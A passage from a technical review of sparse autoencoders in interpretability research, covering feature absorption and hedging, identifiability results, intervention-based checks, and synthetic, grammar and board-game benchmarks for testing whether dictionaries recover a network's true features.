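Even when a loss has a single best solution and training finds it, that solution can be wrong. Suppose a network represents "animal" with the direction $e_1$ and "dog" with a perpendicular direction $e_2$. Every dog is an animal, so the child feature, "dog", never occurs without its parent, "animal". Of 100 inputs, 80 contain an animal that isn't a dog and have the activation $e_1$, and 20 contain a dog and have the activation $e_1+e_2$.

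| Dictionary | Code for the 80 | Code for the 20 | Total L1 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ and $e_2$ (true) | strength 1 | strengths 1 and 1 | 120 | 120 |
| $e_1$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ | strength 1 | strength $\sqrt2$ on the second latent | about 108 | 100 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second is sparser by either measure. Its first latent looks like an "animal" latent but does not activate on dogs, and its second represents "dog and animal" together. More data would not help, and a better optimiser would find this wrong dictionary more reliably. Researchers call this pattern feature absorption and have observed it in trained SAEs.

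Each step towards the wrong dictionary lowers the L1 penalty. If the child's dictionary vector is tilted part of the way towards the parent, to $(e_2+t\,e_1)/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, and the parent latent supplies the remaining $1-t$, the penalty on a dog input is $(1-t)+\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 at $t=0$ to 1.41 at $t=1$. *A is for Absorption* (2024) contains a general proof that the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases, as long as the child ever appears. If a TopK cap replaces the L1 penalty and allows one latent per input, only the wrong dictionary can reconstruct the dogs. If the cap allows two, both dictionaries reconstruct every input and have the same loss.

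The example relies on "animal" and "dog" always having equal strengths. If some inputs had the activation $e_1+2e_2$, the second dictionary would need a strength of $-1$ on its first latent, which most SAEs do not allow. Peng and colleagues use this fact to extend their recovery principle to families of one parent and two children. If a child can be stronger than its parent, and the SAE may use as many latents as the true code, a sufficiently good dictionary has latents that switch on when the parent is present and when each child is. The vectors remain partly undetermined, because a stronger parent latent can make up for subtracting some of the parent's direction from a child's. Comparing the directions of dictionary vectors could therefore underrate an SAE whose latents respond to the right inputs.

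Sparsity can also merge a family in the other direction, by replacing several children with a single shared latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays under a penalty $\lambda$ per active latent. With $k$ children active, each with a part of size $\alpha$ that the shared direction misses, merging is cheaper once

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The formula balances the penalty avoided on $k-1$ latents against the loss of $k$ details, each of which adds $\alpha^2$ to the reconstruction error. With three children and $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Unlike the absorption of "animal" into "dog", this merger makes reconstruction worse, so a lower penalty would prevent it.

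When features form a hierarchy, agreement between training runs also doesn't prove that they found the true dictionary. In the true dictionary, every input that activates "dog" also activates "animal", so no two active sets share "dog" alone. This violates the second condition of Nelson and colleagues' positive theorem. The wrong dictionary satisfies that condition, because each input activates exactly one latent. Two SAEs could both learn the wrong dictionary and match perfectly, so retraining would not reveal the mistake.

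## Differences between factors in data and variables inside a network

The impossibility theorem of 2019 applies to a process that researchers know only through the data it produces. An SAE works on a neural network, where researchers can read and change every weight and activation. SAEs may also have an easier task, because the network's training may already have undone the hardest part of the mixing. But they have to find far more features than the network has dimensions, and nobody has a list of those features to check the results against.

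### Checking a feature by changing it

A researcher studying street photographs cannot move one car in the scene while keeping everything else the same. The equivalent change inside a network takes a few lines of code, which stop the computation at one layer, add a multiple of a dictionary vector to the activation, and run the remaining layers. For example, strengthening a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge should make a language model write about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues check both that the text reliably concerns the bridge when the latent is active and that changing the latent changes the output accordingly. Disentanglement researchers working with real photographs could do only the first kind of check.

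Interventions give information that observation cannot, however much data there is. Suppose that two numbers in an activation, $p$ and $q$, are equal on every real input, and that the output always equals $p$. The remaining layers could be computing any function of the form

$$F(p,q) = p + \zeta\,(p-q),$$

since the second term vanishes whenever $p=q$. Raising $p$ alone by one unit changes the output by $1+\zeta$, which could be large, zero or negative. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) contains a general proof. If an edit pushes activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary, no statistic based on activations and outputs alone determines even the sign of its effect. Anyone with access to the weights can simply compute the gradient, which gives $\zeta$.

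In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and scored SAEs with measures from disentanglement research. The SAEs scored well on whether each latent tracks only one concept, but strengthening a single latent usually shifted several concepts in the model's final layer.

A successful intervention is weaker evidence than a failed one. The effect of a small edit $v$ is linear in $v$ and equals $\nabla F\cdot v$. If an edit along $d_1$ changes an object's position and an edit along $d_2$ changes its size, an edit along $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$ changes both by predictable amounts. One can therefore predict the results of small edits as well with a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees as with the original. One could reject the rotated dictionary because each of its edits changes two things, but that assumes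 position and size are the right things to count.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations that survive such tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several recipes for building XOR from simpler steps, each with different intermediate variables. One recipe checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". To test a recipe, the researchers assigned its variables to groups of neurons, copied the values of one group from one run of the network into another, and checked whether the output changed as the recipe predicts. They tried two recipes, and both passed perfectly, with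 159 successful assignments between them.

The problem grew with network size. For networks that computed a single logic gate, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 with two neurons per layer to 3,700 with five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that but are also far larger, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The test was also more permissive than an SAE, because a variable could correspond to any division of a group's values, whereas a dictionary vector is a single direction.

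Some such restriction is essential. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between them can be arbitrarily complicated. SAEs avoid this because their decoders are linear, but the evidence from interventions then depends on the assumption that the network stores information linearly. Even with that assumption, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, nobody can distinguish two mechanisms that respond identically to all the interventions performed.

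Researchers also disagree about what an edit reveals when it puts the network into a state that no input would produce. In the example above, $\zeta$ matters only when $p$ and $q$ differ, which never happens on real inputs. In his 2026 annotations to the song *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who took part in a dispute over such cases, considers the structure mathematically real but grants that it may be irrelevant to how the network normally works. Access to the network's internals is still a clear advantage for SAEs, mainly because it lets researchers rule out bad interpretations.

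### A head start from learning to predict

The 2019 theorem allows factors to mix in nonlinear ways, which makes the true ones especially hard to find. Training a network to predict may remove much of this freedom. A language model gives the next token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\eta(x)\cdot t(y))$, where $\eta(x)$ is the last activation before the output for the text $x$, and $t(y)$ is a learned vector for the token. Suppose that a second model, with $\eta'$ and $t'$, gives the same probabilities for every text. Comparing each token with a fixed token $y_0$ cancels the normalising constants and leaves

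$$\eta(x)\cdot\big(t(y)-t(y_0)\big) = \eta'(x)\cdot\big(t'(y)-t'(y_0)\big).$$

Each token supplies one linear equation. If the differences between token vectors span the whole space, these equations imply that the two networks can differ only by a linear map, $\eta(x)=A\,\eta'(x)$, with the same matrix $A$ for every text.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends this 2021 result to earlier layers. This matters because researchers often train SAEs on middle layers, whose activations affect the output through many nonlinear steps. If the outputs of two networks match, their earlier activations match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$, where $1+L$ bounds how much the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances. The guarantee weakens quickly as $L$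 grows. If the later layers change distances by at most 10%, the square root is already 0.46.

Real networks match only roughly. For two independently trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, the average mismatch between representations was 0.219 of their diameter after the best reordering and flipping of coordinates, and 0.131 after the best linear map. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of such models as excellent, but in this pair the linear map still left about 60% of the mismatch that remained after reordering and flipping.

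Agreement between networks does not show that either has recovered the variables behind the data. Klindt and colleagues rely on a stronger theorem for that, proved by Reizinger and colleagues in 2024. It states that a network trained to classify recovers the underlying variables up to a linear map, under these assumptions:

- The variables lie on the surface of a sphere and form clusters that correspond to the classes.
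- A continuous encoder and a linear classifier together reach the lowest possible loss.
- The representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are variables.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that superposition violates the last assumption, and note that this kind of theory often assumes dense variables, whereas SAEs need sparse ones. Training also does not push a network to keep a variable that does not help with its task.

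When only a linear map remains and there are no more variables than dimensions, the rest can be fairly easy. In the same paper on representation learning, Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets and applied independent component analysis to the codes. This method averaged 0.65 on a score for whether each coordinate tracks only one factor, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. The comparison used labels to choose the best settings for each method, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than what a user without labels would get. The supporting theorem also assumes independent, non-Gaussian factors, perfect reconstruction, and images whose differences roughly reflect differences in the factors.

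The guarantee of recovery up to a linear map therefore mainly covers cases that don't need an overcomplete dictionary. It could plausibly extend to superposition. If it does, SAEs have a large advantage over VAEs, which had to undo the nonlinear mixing themselves. The two research programs would also be more alike than they look, because a network's features would be the factors of its data after a linear map.

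### More features than dimensions

A VAE with ten coordinates cannot give eleven factors a coordinate each. An SAE has room to spare, but the extra vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so editing one feature also affects the apparent strength of others. For a dictionary of $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, the squared cosine similarities between one vector and all the others add up, on average, to at least

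$$\frac{m}{n}-1.$$

For 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions, this is about 4.3. An edit of length one along a typical vector changes its own inner product by 1, while the squared changes in the other 4,095 inner products add up to at least 4.3. Each of these changes is small, typically around 0.03, and most may have little effect on the network. But the effects can accumulate when many features change at once, and some pairs of vectors in a real dictionary are much closer than average. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) relates the distortion an intervention causes in a model's output to the dictionary's coherence, and finds that this distortion stays limited when the vectors are almost perpendicular. Having more features than dimensions thus weakens the advantage that interventions give SAEs.

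A more basic difficulty is that the right number of latents is unknown. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example in a 2024 personal essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A network represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour vectors to one of three shape vectors. Six latents are enough, with two active on each input. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the choice would be between 200 latents and 10,000. The larger SAE has sparser codes but misses the structure that the network uses.

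This complicates the case for ever larger SAEs. Templeton and colleagues suspected that their model had many more features than their largest SAE had found. They may be right, but finding more interpretable latents with larger SAEs is weak evidence for it, because latents for combinations of features, such as "red triangle", are interpretable too.

### No agreed list of features

Researchers could score a VAE on dSprites because they knew the factors behind every image, but nobody has a comparable record for a language model. In their paper on SAEs, Nelson and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot evaluate whether a dictionary matches the true concepts without access to those concepts.

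The contrast is partly between benchmarks and real applications, since nobody has a complete list of factors for ordinary photographs either. Even the dSprites labels depend on a choice of axes, and recording positions along the two diagonals would make a different VAE look disentangled. This hardly matters for simple shapes, because everyone accepts horizontal and vertical position as reasonable factors. It is much less clear whether a language model should have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both, and a score could go up or down depending on the answer.

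Klindt and colleagues propose using interpretability in place of labels. They assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of two, so a cell that responds only to elephants is better than one that responds to both elephants and balls. Researchers can then use human judgements to score a dictionary without labels. In one standard test, people see several words that activate the same latent and one intruder, and try to pick out the intruder. But Klindt and colleagues point out that such judgements depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

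Judging an SAE's features by their interpretability also assumes that the network divides the world as people do. Smith gives the counterexample of a variable that counts how many times an internal procedure has repeated. This variable could be essential to the computation and still look meaningless to anyone who saw only the texts that activate it. Finding it would lower the SAE's score on a test based on interpretability.

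### Whether a network has one true set of features

The missing list would be only a practical problem if a network had one correct set of features. The realist view is that such a set exists, and this view underlies the hope of finding every feature in a model and checking whether any is dangerous. A 2024 post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, proposes that true features should be a property of the network's weights and recognisable without the full dataset. It is unclear whether SAEs meet this demanding standard, because they learn from activations on a particular body of text, and different text could produce a different dictionary for the same network.

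A trained network may not have a single best description, although realists can point out that it is a fixed object, so there are facts about how it works. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different quantities but give identical predictions.

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim, which Smith considers well supported, is that networks represent many things as directions. The strong claim is that networks represent everything this way, so a large enough dictionary would describe the whole computation. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a simple meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith doubts both the strong claim and this assumption.

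A latent's role can depend on the circuit that uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in certain sentences, but looked more specialised in the texts that activated them most strongly. A system can also act on something without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, and there may be no single place in the program that stores the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit.

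These arguments cast much more doubt on the idea of a complete catalogue of features than on the features SAEs have already found. Smith, who works on SAEs, still thinks SAEs can reveal worrying representations. On this view, however, the absence of worrying features from a model's dictionary does not show that the model is safe.

Paulo and Belrose draw a more sceptical conclusion from their finding that SAEs with different seeds learn different dictionaries. They see a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete list of what the network uses. In their view, there are various useful ways to divide the space of activations, and each category can be split further. A pragmatist can still call a dictionary bad, for instance if it fails to predict what the network will do or gives no control over it.

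The seed results are also compatible with realism, since a network could have one true set of features that imperfect training fails to recover. Better evidence for pragmatism would be two different dictionaries that both reconstruct the activations well and both predict the effects of interventions on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations of this kind by exhaustively searching tiny networks, but nobody can do that for a language model.

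### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

The two views call for different tests. Nelson and colleagues supply the vocabulary in their representation-learning paper. A method has statistical identifiability if independent runs give nearly the same representation, and structural identifiability if every run gives nearly the true one. For representations $f$ and $f'$ from two runs, and true variables $u$, the conditions are

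$$\|f-h(f')\|\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|h(f)-u\|\le\epsilon,$$

where $h$ is some simple transformation, such as a reordering with changes of sign. Disentanglement is the special case of structural identifiability in which the true variables are independent.

The distance between two runs limits how accurate they can both be. If both are within $\epsilon$ of the truth, up to order and sign, they are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. So if the best matching leaves a distance of $\delta$ between them, at least one must be $\delta/2$ or more from the truth. But runs that agree can still be wrong, as the wrong dictionary for "animal" and "dog" showed.

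For a realist, agreement between runs is what Nelson and colleagues call a "bare minimum" for research that aims to uncover a network's true mechanism. A pragmatist need not treat disagreement as a sign of error. If one run has a latent for dogs and another has latents for individual breeds, both may describe the network accurately at different levels of detail, even if their matching score is low.

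Whichever view is right, some uses of SAEs require different training runs to find the same latents. A company that uses an SAE latent to monitor a model for deception needs to know whether retraining the SAE would produce that latent again. If it would not, the company's SAE may also be missing other latents that matter just as much.

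## Tests in which the right answer is known

The most direct way to test a method that looks for hidden parts is to build data from known parts and check whether the method finds them. How much the test shows depends on how closely the constructed data resemble real data. Disentanglement researchers found that their benchmarks were unrealistic because every factor varied independently of the others.

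### Correlated factors in disentanglement research

Real factors are seldom independent. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, though height and foot length are separate properties. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) tested how disentanglement methods handle such correlations. They used the six VAE methods from the 2019 study to train 4,260 models on image datasets in which one pair of factors tended to rise and fall together. The pair's values were normally distributed around a straight line, and a narrower spread meant a stronger correlation.

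One experiment used Shapes3D, a set of images of a coloured object in a room, and correlated the object's size with the viewing angle. An entanglement score measured how hard it was to separate two factors in the code. At the strongest correlation, the score averaged 0.38 for size and angle, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without the correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller on dSprites (0.17 against 0.13) and on a set of robot-arm images (0.20 against 0.16), and weak correlations did little harm on any of the three datasets. In the model with the best disentanglement score on the strongly correlated Shapes3D images, one coordinate tracked size and angle rising together, and another tracked departures from that trend. The standard scores, computed over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

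The cause is the VAE's independent prior. If one coordinate stood for size and another for angle, the model would assign probability to every combination of the two, including combinations that never occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the true factors are correlated, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of the images exactly only if its code is entangled. The right answer therefore fits the data worse than an entangled code does, whereas in the 2019 theorem it was one of many that fit equally well.

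Extra information repaired much of the damage. A simple correction using labels for 100 images lowered the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement.

An SAE's loss has no independent prior of this kind, so correlated features don't necessarily cause the same trouble. Whether they do depends on how many latents the SAE has and how many it may use at once.

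### Thousands of features in a hundred dimensions

Early synthetic tests of SAEs were easy. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a test with four perpendicular features that switch on independently in a space of 50 dimensions. An SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Korznikov and colleagues point out that such tests typically used at most about twice as many features as dimensions, while the dictionaries in real use are at least 32 times the size of the activation. They therefore generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct L0, which nobody could do for a real network.

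When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. Only three of the 3,200 true features had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) in the BatchTopK dictionary. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider respectable. In 100 dimensions, a set of 3,200 vectors can probably roughly approximate almost any activation, so 20 wrong vectors can add up to nearly the right one.

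TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the dictionary, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other three designs did worse. Korznikov and colleagues credit TopK's hard cap on how many features can be active on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The cap doesn't match these data, though, because each feature switched on at random and the number active on one input varied around 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK allows for such variation and still did far worse, so an assumption can evidently help training even when it is slightly false.

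In a second experiment, the features had very unequal frequencies, as they seem to in language models. The most common was active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, which makes the result look worse than it is for some purposes. With this distribution of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A TopK SAE that found only that 43% would still describe most of the activity in the data, though it would be of little use for finding a rare but dangerous feature.

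The features in this test are also probably more crowded than those in a real network. If feature directions are random, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour here, but only about 0.14 among a billion features in a space of 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Gemma-2-2B's. By the compressed-sensing estimate, the synthetic space also has less than half as much room to spare as Gemma's would with 73,728 features and 160 active. The experiment shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well while recovering almost none of the true features, but the recovery rates may not apply to language models.

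### Correlated features and too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that correlation between features does harm when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. A latent for one feature then picks up part of a correlated feature, because including a little of both gives better reconstruction than capturing the first exactly and ignoring the second. They call this feature hedging.

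Their simplest case has two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of strength 1, and an SAE with a single latent. A short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that the latent is active, with strength 1, exactly when $f_1$ is present. The squared error is lowest if the reconstruction includes the average amount of $f_2$, both when $f_1$ is present and when it is absent. The decoder's constant term should therefore contain $P(f_2\mid \text{not } f_1)$ of the direction $f_2$, and the latent's dictionary vector should contain the difference:

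$$s = P(f_2\mid f_1) - P(f_2\mid \text{not } f_1).$$

The trained SAEs behaved much as this formula predicts:

| Relation between the features | $P(f_2\mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2\mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Predicted $s$ | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | $f_1$ alone |
| $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | $f_1$ plus about a quarter as much $f_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, if the L1 penalty was low |
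| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

A higher L1 penalty prevented the mixing only for the positive correlation, where responding to $f_2$ would make the latent fire more often. In the second and fourth rows, mixing does not increase the latent's activity, so the penalty does not prevent it. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned both correlated features correctly.

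The negative case may cause the most trouble in practice because most concepts exclude most others. An SAE latent for French poetry could contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter direction, even though Harry Potter has nothing to do with French poetry.

In language models, Chanin and colleagues had to look for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and a copy without them. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's dictionary vector should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. The difference was largest in small SAEs and fell steeply with SAE size, but was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

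Hedging predicts the decline with size. It is less certain that hedging explains what remains in the largest SAEs, because the random directions may be too weak a control. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so any change to a dictionary vector might tend to lie along the same directions as new latents, even without hedging.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with room for every feature can still be wrong if the SAE isn't allowed to use enough latents at once. Researchers usually treat L0, the average number of latents active per input, as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest curve. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this comparison can favor the wrong dictionary.

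In one experiment, BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents were trained on activations built from 50 perpendicular, correlated features, with 11 active on average. At the correct L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several correlated features. This incorrect dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Mixing lowers the error because each active latent can also reconstruct part of the features that the SAE has too few active latents to represent separately. At an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many remained correct.

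Better optimisation would not solve this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In an example with five features, two of them active on average, they started training from the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8, and the SAE moved away from that dictionary. In the larger example, an SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, whereas one whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the true features.

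Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors as a guide, since latents that mix the same features have similar vectors. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Latents also predicted labelled concepts best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too sparse by this standard.

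The figure of 200 is tentative because the curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range, and the authors recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. Another known-answer test on Gemma-2-2B, reported in *A is for Absorption*, favored a lower L0. The latents that best detected a word's first letter came from SAEs with an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second half, though the paper warns against treating these ranges as optimal. There may be no single correct value, because an L0 that suits one latent can be too low for another.

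### Absorption in a spelling test

Absorption, which kept the "animal" latent from activating on dogs, does not require a small dictionary or a low cap. *A is for Absorption* changed its four-feature example so that one feature appeared only when another did. The SAE then represented that pair incorrectly but still recovered the two independent features.

They then looked for the same pattern in language models, using a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to find the direction for each letter in the activations of Gemma-2-2B. One public SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches. The latent did not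 activate on "short", although the model can spell that word.

Instead, a latent that responds to variants of "short" was active. Its dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers switched it off, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. When they first removed the S direction from its vector, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the letter information in the "short" latent, which anyone relying on the "starts with S" latent would have missed.

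This happened to some degree in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where one absorbing latent dominates and the main latents do not activate at all. First letters may be an unusually bad case, though. A word's spelling is fixed, so a latent for that word always occurs with the same first letter, while many other concepts are less consistently linked.

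The remedies for hedging and absorption conflict. Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. Hedging makes a parent latent respond more to the child, while absorption makes it respond less. Chanin and colleagues used these opposing effects in a synthetic example with one parent and three children. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary's loss, the errors nearly cancelled and the SAE came close to the true features. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance the errors for every family of features.

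### A larger synthetic benchmark

Each of these examples isolates one difficulty. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in a benchmark with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. The most common feature is active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below its root and four children per parent. A child can be active only when its parent is, and its activation grows with its parent's. Two children of the same parent are never active together. Weaker random correlations link features across the whole set.

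The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well. The benchmark scores each latent as a detector of the true feature closest to it. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, despite poor explained variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were similar in both recovery and reconstruction. No design came near a perfect score at any L0. Raising L0 made latents detect more true cases but also produced more false positives. The benchmark did not test TopK, the best design in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

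Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations and linearly readable. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the SAEs' failure, because each probe's threshold was chosen using the labels, while a latent counted as active whenever its value was above zero. Some of the SAEs' errors could be false positives with small values, which a higher threshold would remove.

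O'Neill and colleagues proved that an ordinary one-step encoder must miss some codes. Matching Pursuit SAEs should be better at finding codes, because they choose their latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next. Surprisingly, they scored poorly on recovery, despite having the highest explained variance in the benchmark. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit rose while its recovery got worse. They conclude that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions. A stronger encoder can apparently make a wrong dictionary better at reconstruction, though other multi-step encoders might still help.

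Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that nonlinear features, a common explanation for the failures of SAEs on real models, cannot explain the poor results on this benchmark, because its features are linear by construction. They are right about these data, but real models may also have nonlinear features, so the argument does not show how much of the failure on real models has the same cause. The benchmark also builds in a mismatch between dictionary size and number of features, which makes some hedging unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as the problem that new designs should solve.

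Its realism is hard to judge. The crowding of features is plausible, with a similarity of about 0.15 between a typical feature and its closest neighbour, and SAE designs rank in much the same order on it as on language models. But the number of features, the depth of the trees and the strength of the correlations are guesses, and the paper acknowledges that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

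### Networks trained on grammars and games

Another approach is to train a real network on a subject whose rules are known. The network learns its own way of storing information, so these tests are more realistic than tests on synthetic activations. However, researchers know only the facts behind the data, not the features that the network uses.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) followed the example of disentanglement research in an early study of this kind, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained small language models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes first, and a fragment of English grammar. More than 99% of the strings the models generated were valid. SAEs trained on the models' activations had latents for adjectives and other parts of speech, for deeply nested brackets, and for the moment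 when exactly one more expression was needed.

The results depended heavily on details of training. On the arithmetic language, the model still produced valid expressions 99.9% of the time after the researchers replaced its activations with reconstructions from TopK SAEs. When they normalised both inputs and reconstructions, the figure was zero. SAEs with an L1 penalty did worse in most settings and consistently failed to yield interpretable latents.

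The latents also had little influence on the models' output, even when they matched a known property well. Fixing the "one more expression" latent at zero, or at its highest value in either direction, did not change how many expressions the model wrote. In four examples that needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, it wrote the correct number each time. Fixing the adjective latent had almost no effect on the mix of words. Either other latents carried the same information, or the model's second block recomputed it from the preceding tokens. Menon and colleagues propose changing the training loss to favour latents with causal effects, much as later disentanglement methods used pairs of related images.

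Board games provide more facts to check SAEs against. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two models trained only on lists of moves, one for chess and one for Othello. Earlier work had shown that linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and checked them against every combination of piece and square, 768 for chess and 128 for Othello.

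The first score, coverage, takes the F1 of the single latent that best detects each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averages over all facts. The second, board reconstruction, can use several latents for the same fact. It counts a fact as true if any latent that detects it with at least 95% precision is active.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
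|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs were picking up something the models had learned. The gap between the two scores shows that most of the board can be recovered from the latents, but few facts have a latent of their own. A latent may respond to a knight on f3 only in certain common arrangements of pieces, so it is rarely wrong but misses many cases. If the chess model represents those arrangements as units, the SAE could be right and the researchers' list wrong. The success of the linear probes makes this less likely, since it shows that the individual facts have their own directions.

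The table gives the best SAE for each score, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the board. The usual label-free measures helped somewhat, since the best SAEs tended to combine few active latents with good reconstruction. But SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on those measures, while the larger ones did better on both board scores. The SAEs predate BatchTopK and Matryoshka, so the exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

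### A supervised dictionary for a language task

For ordinary language models, researchers can sometimes work out which variables matter for a narrow task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the parts of the network involved and found that the prediction depends on the name that should come next, the repeated name, and their order.

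With these labels they built a dictionary directly. The vector for "the next name is Mary", for instance, is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\,[a(p)\mid \mathrm{IO}(p)=\mathrm{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}\,[a(p)].$$

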